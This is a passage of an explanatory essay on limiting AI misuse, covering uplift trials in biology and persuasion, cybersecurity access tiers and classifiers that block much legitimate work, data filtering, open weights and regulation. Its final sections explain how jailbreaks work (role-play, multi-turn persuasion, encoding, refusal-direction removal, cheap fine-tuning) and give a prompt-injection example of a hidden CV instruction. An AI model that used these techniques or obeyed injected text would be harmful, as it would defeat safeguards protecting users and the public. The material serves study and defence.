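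The companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's June 2026 report, for example, concerned campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. Reporting a clever attack shows that a company is vigilant and advertises how capable its model is. A company may also prefer to stay quiet about cases that could embarrass it or lead to lawsuits. These incentives don't make the cases false, and outside evidence supports some of them, such as the articles that investigators found online. But the reports are therefore much better evidence of which kinds of misuse occur than of how often they occur.

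Company reports also rarely show what the same people would have achieved without the model. Researchers need a trial with a comparison group to estimate that.

### Trials in biology

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology laboratory procedure, some with help from models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute generally scores such instructions out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It also had some of the instructions tried in a laboratory to check the scoring.

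Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that people succeeded 4.7 times as often. If r is the ratio, then

p₁ = r p₀ / (1 − p₀ + r p₀)

and the uplift depends on how well people do without a model:

| Chance with the internet alone | Chance with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| 40% | 76% | 36 points |

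In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices carry out laboratory work, which is harder than writing good instructions for it. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks modelled on a virology workflow. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

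The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for novices from the models of mid-2025. It cannot rule out a smaller one. For a difference in completion rates, a rough 95% interval runs from 9 points worse to 6 points better. The number of people each group needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

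A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. No laboratory trial is likely to be that large, but a rise of 2 percentage points would matter for a weapon that could kill many people.

Critics disagree about which kind of test to trust. Some say that written tests exaggerate the danger because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained only by practice. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in 2025 that developers had relied too much on this idea and so underestimated the risk. The laboratory trial gives some support to the first view, since help that looks impressive in written tests did not clearly enable more people to finish the work. But it tested novices using models that are now well over a year old. A trained biologist with a current model might gain more, or might need less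 help and so gain less.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### Trials of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

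*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. About two fifths of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

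The human opponents in the first study were ordinary people recruited online. They are a weak substitute for professional advertising, which would be a political campaign's best alternative to a model. Participants in both studies were also paid to take part, whereas most voters would never spend ten minutes arguing with a political chatbot.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to answer both objections in *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*. In two experiments with 10,417 people, talking to a chatbot was about as persuasive as seeing a real campaign advertisement. After adding the cost of reaching voters, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But conventional campaigns are much easier to expand, because they do not depend on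 people agreeing to chat. Influence operations have likewise had more trouble finding an audience than producing arguments.

### When the same skill protects and harms

Uplift also applies to people with good aims. A programmer can use a model to find flaws in software and report them to its makers to fix. A criminal who ran the same check could keep the flaws secret and use them to attack the software's users. Finding flaws is therefore dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and a request to check code may look the same whoever sends it.

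The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up each side. If attackers need ten days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a website takes seven days to install the fix, the website is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the website is exposed for five. If AI also helps the owner install the fix within a day, the website is safe again.

Attackers and defenders both already use AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case, from May 2026, of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. The group planned to use the attack on a large scale, but its own errors probably interfered. Google found the flaw, told the maker, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Google also uses its own AI agents to look for flaws.

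Software makers can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to everyone, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. It is also harder in biology to tell who has good aims. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research could help scientists weaken such a virus or help someone make one more dangerous. The application focused on weakening the virus, and the classifiers let it through. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

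## How can misuse be limited without blocking legitimate use?

A dual-use request can look the same whether it comes from an honest user or a criminal, so a developer that has only the text must either help both or refuse both. To do better, the developer needs to know who is asking, what else they have asked for, and how much its model adds to what they could already do.

### Usage policies, monitoring and bans

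Customers of large developers agree to usage policies, which can forbid a whole subject or only certain purposes. Until 2025, Anthropic's policy prohibited campaign and lobbying material in general. That year the company narrowed the rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target particular voters, so a volunteer can now use Claude to draft a leaflet. Rules about purpose block fewer legitimate uses, but they are harder to enforce because the purpose is seldom clear from a single request. An employer that tells its screening assistant to reject people with career gaps may be breaking the policy without the developer noticing.

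Developers therefore look for patterns across many requests. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and that criminals make a certain kind of request three times as often as other people. If each request counts as separate evidence, the odds that an account is a criminal's after k such requests are

odds = 3ᵏ / 9,999

After ten requests the odds are about 6 to 1. But if a criminal spreads the ten requests over five accounts, two on each, the odds for each account are 9 to 9,999, or less than one in 1,000. Real requests are not independent, so suspicion grows more slowly, but the example shows why investigators try to link accounts, for instance by payment details or internet addresses. OpenAI discovered the Russian campaign with the fake Israeli think tank by following up some AI-generated social media posts, then banned the cluster of accounts behind it.

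This kind of search needs records. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. The policy still has a drawback for honest customers who do confidential work, such as law firms and hospitals.

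A banned user can open another account or go to a different company. Developers can make this harder by sharing what they learn. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists information sharing and early warning systems among the common protective measures. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a false match could shut an innocent person out of several services at once.

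### Where to draw the line in cybersecurity

In mid-2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. In cybersecurity, an exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to attack a system.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
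| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

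The first category includes some techniques that defenders regularly use to test their own systems, such as evading detection. Anthropic prohibits these because they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work is routine for professional testers and is legitimate if the system's owner has given permission, but a classifier can't confirm that permission from the text.

Classifiers also make mistakes on borderline requests. To let fewer dangerous requests through, Anthropic added a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

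The rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do. If only Fable can find a flaw, the request is high-risk. Once many models can find it, refusing would no longer stop an attacker, and Anthropic would rather help defenders fix it. This is sensible for any one flaw, but when uplift is measured against rival models, the overall risk can rise while each model seems to add little.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold counts everything AI has added since then. But this baseline becomes less useful over time for judging what withholding a particular model would achieve, because nobody today is limited to the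 tools of 2021.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. Three days after the release, a US government order interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

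Switching to a weaker model burdens honest users less than refusing to answer. This is safe only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous part of the task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the weaker model in Anthropic's system, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch, but the burden fell unevenly. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose the better model for much of the working day.

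Checking people's identity can help where their requests look the same. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for an exploit is a criminal, and that 10% of the criminals and 90% of the honest testers would pass a check. The odds among those who pass are

(1/99) × (0.1/0.9) = 1/891

After the check, there is one criminal for every 891 honest testers, instead of one for every 99. The check has also blocked a tenth of the honest testers.

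In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
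| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps review each case |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to test them, must also show evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or published research. No tier allows extortion, election interference or denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

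Several rules protect approved accounts, because a criminal who steals one gets past every check. Organisations in the Defense tier must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the higher tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts.

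OpenAI similarly promises, in its cybersecurity action plan, stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers, including the US government, would get access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities first.

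Restricted access has already helped defenders. Anthropic's programme for Mythos began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and was expanding to about 200 by the summer, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Some of these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). That total does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

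Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a different concern, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. An approved security firm has an advantage over a competitor still waiting for a decision. Independent researchers can't apply for the Red Team tier, however skilled they are. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. These private companies' decisions resemble professional licensing, but without the usual rights of appeal.

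### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They search the pretraining corpus for documents on topics such as making pathogens more harmful, and remove them. Searching for a list of suspicious terms takes little compute but also flags harmless documents, so developers can then use a classifier to determine which of the flagged documents to keep.

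O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this two-step method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose only protection was training added afterwards.

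This resistance is the main advantage of filtering over safety training, which usually leaves the knowledge in the model. But the 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' original training text, so an attacker with more money could train them further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can look things up with a search engine.

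In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that filtering pretraining data cut a model's margin over random guessing by 33% on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Its score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The model knew little about the subject even without filtering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about larger models than the 33% figure suggests.

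Rathi and Radford (2026) had stronger results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to neighbouring subjects than removing whole documents. Filtering also worked better in larger models. In the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000.

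Filtering training data suits narrow knowledge because relatively few documents contain it. The steps for growing a particular pathogen may appear in a few thousand papers, and most users will never miss them. Filtering is less suited to general skills, which models learn from ordinary text. A developer could delete every example of malware and still have a model that finds flaws in software, because it would learn to do so from programmers' routine bug fixes. Similarly, removing documents would not stop a model from writing a warm, fluent letter for a fraudster while still letting it write one for a charity worker.

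The Frontier Model Forum warns that even if a filter removes a narrow piece of dangerous knowledge from the training data, a model may work it out by combining harmless facts from different fields. Better reasoning should make this easier. Filtering out too much biology would also weaken models that help develop vaccines.

### Should developers release model weights?

Most of the measures above depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. A person who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, so the developer cannot check their identity, see their requests or ban them. The licence may forbid misuse, but the developer will rarely know when someone breaks it. The user can also leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes such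 training on Meta's model. It cost less than $200, and the model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

A developer also can't recall an open-weight model. If someone discovers a dangerous use after release, a company that hosts its own model can add a safeguard for all users the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version, but the old copies will keep working. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, this is a strong argument against releasing the weights.

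Open-weight models also have substantial benefits. Researchers need access to a model's internals for work such as Karvonen and Marks's method of editing out racial and gender bias. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. People in countries that Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't serve can use these models, and nobody can suddenly cut off their access, which is what happened to Fable 5's users in June 2026. Open models also limit the power of a few companies to decide who gets the best tools. Much of the research on safeguards, including *Deep Ignorance*, relies on models that outsiders can inspect and alter.

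Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They found that research at the time was insufficient to measure this for most kinds of misuse. The standard is fair, but the marginal risk changes as models improve. An open model that writes slightly better spam adds little harm, whereas one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might add a great deal.

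Developers can test how dangerous an open-weight model could become before they release it. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields, and only slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss after these tests. Testing such a version informs the release decision better than testing a model that still refuses harmful requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals first.

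Delaying the release of open weights can also help. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. A closed release with monitoring therefore gives some warning of how people will misuse the open models that follow. It also gives defenders a little time to prepare, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". A few months help less in biology because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. The case for holding back weights is therefore much stronger there than in most of cybersecurity.

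### Laws aimed at the misuser

Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. The US wire fraud statute carries a sentence of up to 20 years, and prosecutors don't have to show that the model was flawed. Laws like this don't burden honest users. But police have to find the fraudster, and the scam networks that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria are hard for American or European courts to reach.

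The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect too late to help the victims of the images Grok generated in January 2026. The act covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not making a fake of an adult and keeping it private. Britain went further in February 2026, when a law took effect that makes it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to create it.

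### Duties on the developer

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management by AI developers was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn common practices into law. All twelve company policies that METR examined included safeguards for released models, and nine set conditions for halting a release. These are the main public rules for developers as of December 2026:

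| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that sign it; the safety chapter is for the most capable models | Define measurable levels of risk, apply safeguards, report serious incidents | A voluntary way to meet binding duties that began in August 2025; the EU has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |
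| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
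| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 |

The two state laws mainly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. A large developer in California must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how it will respond. If it breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, so it can make vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones. The EU code is stricter here because its signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

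Companies are adjusting their policies to these rules. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets California's law and the EU code. Like the laws, the framework depends on how much computing power was used in training, whereas OpenAI's older policy does not. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on certain biological data could be more harmful than a large one used to write poetry.

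The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. Because the accord is voluntary, it lacks the penalties of the state laws.

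### Who should bear the burden?

The simplest view is that the person who misuses a model should be held responsible, because that person chose to do harm. We don't usually blame a carmaker when a robber drives away from a bank. This approach works reasonably well when the harm is limited and the police can find the person responsible. It works badly for a biological weapon, because imprisoning the attacker would not reverse the resulting epidemic.

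In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI this is often the developer, which knows what its model can do and can protect millions of people with one safeguard. But a developer that pays for every misuse, and gains little from any one honest request, will block too many legitimate requests. The employer or hospital using the model often knows more about the purpose of a request, and a platform such as X is best placed to stop an image from spreading.

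Making developers pay for harm afterwards may not give them enough incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, which makes it worth $100 million to society. A company with assets of $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most $10 million to the company, which therefore has a financial reason not to adopt it. Steven Shavell argued more generally in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the case for safety rules that apply in advance is stronger when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably not be sued.

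In October 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. This would reduce OpenAI's own share of the duties, but it would also fill a gap. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could check identities and look for suspicious patterns even though the original developer cannot. When someone runs the model on their own computer, no host can make these checks, and the last safeguard before criminal law is the developer's decision whether to release the weights.

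## Why can a prompt undo safety training?

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse certain requests without removing its ability to answer them, so a jailbreak only has to make the refusal unlikely again. The recruiter got the list by presenting a forbidden request as a scene for a novel, although nothing in the model had changed.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

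Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict, but someone can write a prompt in which a refusal would violate a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. The model answers if its training to follow instructions or continue text has a stronger effect than its training to refuse.

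The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises when a model can handle inputs that its safety training never covered. Pretraining includes text in many languages and formats, whereas safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. A model may therefore understand an unusual request well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it. A weaker model that could not understand the request would be safe from this kind of attack.

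Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and their attacks worked on all 32 requests in a set based on the companies' own safety tests. That success alone does not show why the attacks worked, but a control gives better evidence. When the researchers reversed the instructions that had discouraged refusal, the attack failed on every request, so its effect came from what the instructions said and not merely from their length or strangeness. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) later found signs of the same conflict in models' attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each earlier token gets.

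Mismatched generalisation can occur without clever wording. Many models now act through tool calls, structured commands that other software carries out, such as one to change a student's grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Adding safety reminders to the instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. The requests with tools also named particular tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

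### The main classes of jailbreak

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. Six broad classes cover most of what matters here, and each fits one or both of the causes:

| Class | Main cause | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Competing objectives | Training rewards staying in character, and a refusal breaks the scene. |
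| Persuasion over several turns | Competing objectives | Each request is a small step from what the model has already written, so no single message looks harmful. |
| Disguised or encoded requests | Mismatched generalisation | The model can work out the meaning, but the text looks unlike anything it learned to refuse. |
| Less-covered languages | Mismatched generalisation | The model learned the language in pretraining but saw little safety training in it. |
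| Very long contexts | Both | Many examples of compliance set a pattern to continue, and safety training probably includes few inputs that long. |
| Automated search | Either | A program tries many variations and keeps those that make refusal less likely. |

The classes often occur together. Role-play is among the most common, and several well-known families of prompts build on it. Persuasion over several turns is hard to detect because the bad intent is spread over the conversation, and a filter that looks for harmful content in messages may not flag the early ones. The user can also refer back to the model's own answers to press it further, as *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes.

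In long contexts, how the examples are framed matters as well as what they contain. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models the same eight harmful answers, framed either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents by a third party. The demonstrations swayed the models' answers to other questions by 30 to 32 percentage points more than the documents did. This fits the idea that the model is continuing a pattern of behaviour, since the harmful information was identical in both versions.

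### Refusal in the first few words

Refusals tend to begin the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the model's safety depended on such openings, they supplied the first few words of a refusal to the base model, which had no safety training. Its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because a base model usually continues a refusal as a refusal.

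Qi and colleagues found that when an answer already contained the beginning of a harmful reply, the share of harmful answers from safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the probabilities that safety-trained and base models gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, which they call shallow safety alignment.

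Researchers trace this weakness in safety training to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so raters rarely see or penalise the harmful text that might follow a different opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability p, its loss is −ln p, and the strength with which training pushes its score up is

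push = 1 − p

Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The training push toward that word is one minus its probability, or 0.98. Once the refusal has begun, the next words are easy to predict. If one has a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Training therefore changes the opening far more than the rest. In the two base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the later probabilities were closer to 0.5, so the push on later words is smaller but does not vanish.

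Newer work supports this account but suggests that shallow refusal is a common result of standard training methods rather than a necessary feature of models. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also switch from refusing to helping late in an answer, so a longer refusal is not a complete remedy. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training did, and the effect persisted well into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request in writing before answering, which moved the decision away from the opening words. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

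### A direction for refusal

Refusal also corresponds to a simple pattern in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the model's activation space. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. They also found that a jailbreak produced by automated search worked partly by suppressing this direction.

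The claim that a single direction controls refusal has only partly held up. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, some because they were harmful and others because they were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The directions for these sets differed, but strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. Erasing the safety direction left much of the model's refusal for other reasons in place.

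*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for two small models. Any one of several directions was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but even five directions were not enough when the model refused because it had been instructed to refuse everything.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the original finding only in part. In two of their five models, erasing the direction made refusals more common. But they chose the layer by an automatic rule, and in four of the models the chosen direction failed one of the checks Arditi and colleagues used. Their method may therefore explain some of the disagreement. Changing a single direction still seems to be a good way to control ordinary safety refusals in many open-weight models, though that direction is not the whole mechanism.

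### When the harm signal survives but refusal fails

A jailbreak could work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, or by stopping the model from refusing a request it detects as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without removing the representation of harmfulness.

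Role-play seems to work in this way. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into the same fictional frames. The model's activations still clearly separated harmful from harmless requests while it read them, but the difference had shrunk by the point where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes caused by the role-play restored refusal, which is evidence that those changes had suppressed it. The parts of a frame also interacted, so a persona that had little effect alone could matter once the prompt included a scenario.

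In languages with less training data, models can also detect a harmful request without refusing it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested whether activations reveal harmful requests in 23 languages. In most of them, a score based on the activations was higher for the harmful request than for the harmless one in more than 85% of random pairs, including in some languages where the model seldom refused, although the signal was weaker. This refines the idea of mismatched generalisation, since detection of harm had carried over to these languages better than refusal had.

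The same link can be hard to repair using a language with weak safety training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a refusal direction found in one language well covered by safety training works in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that directions from languages with good or partial safety training transferred widely, but those from the most weakly protected languages did not reliably control refusal in any language.

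Other jailbreaks do hide a request's harm from the model. *HARC* (2026) compared a role-play attack, an automated attack and one that disguised requests as code. The role-play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, the automated attack suppressed the harm signal, and the disguise suppressed both. In the first two attacks, both signals recovered while the model was writing its answer, too late for it to change course. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that a model's internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that one explanation may not fit every jailbreak, and that a technique may work for requests about violence but not cyberattacks.

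Chance also plays a large part in which jailbreaks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made 150 small models from 25 collections of pretraining data. For each collection, they used three pretraining runs that differed only in random starting point and data order, then gave every model the same safety training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

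The weak spots of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 when the data also differed. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from a new run in only 27% of comparisons. The choice of data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are better at explaining why jailbreaks exist than at predicting which ones will work on a given model.

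### Prompt injection and retraining

In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source overrides the instructions of the person or company using the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve it. Unlike in a jailbreak, the recruiter is the victim rather than the attacker, and safety training doesn't forbid approving a CV.

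*SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal, getting content that the model was trained to refuse, and prompt injection by its method, overriding trusted instructions. One attack can be both. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an injection that takes over an AI agent may also lead it to use its tools unsafely.

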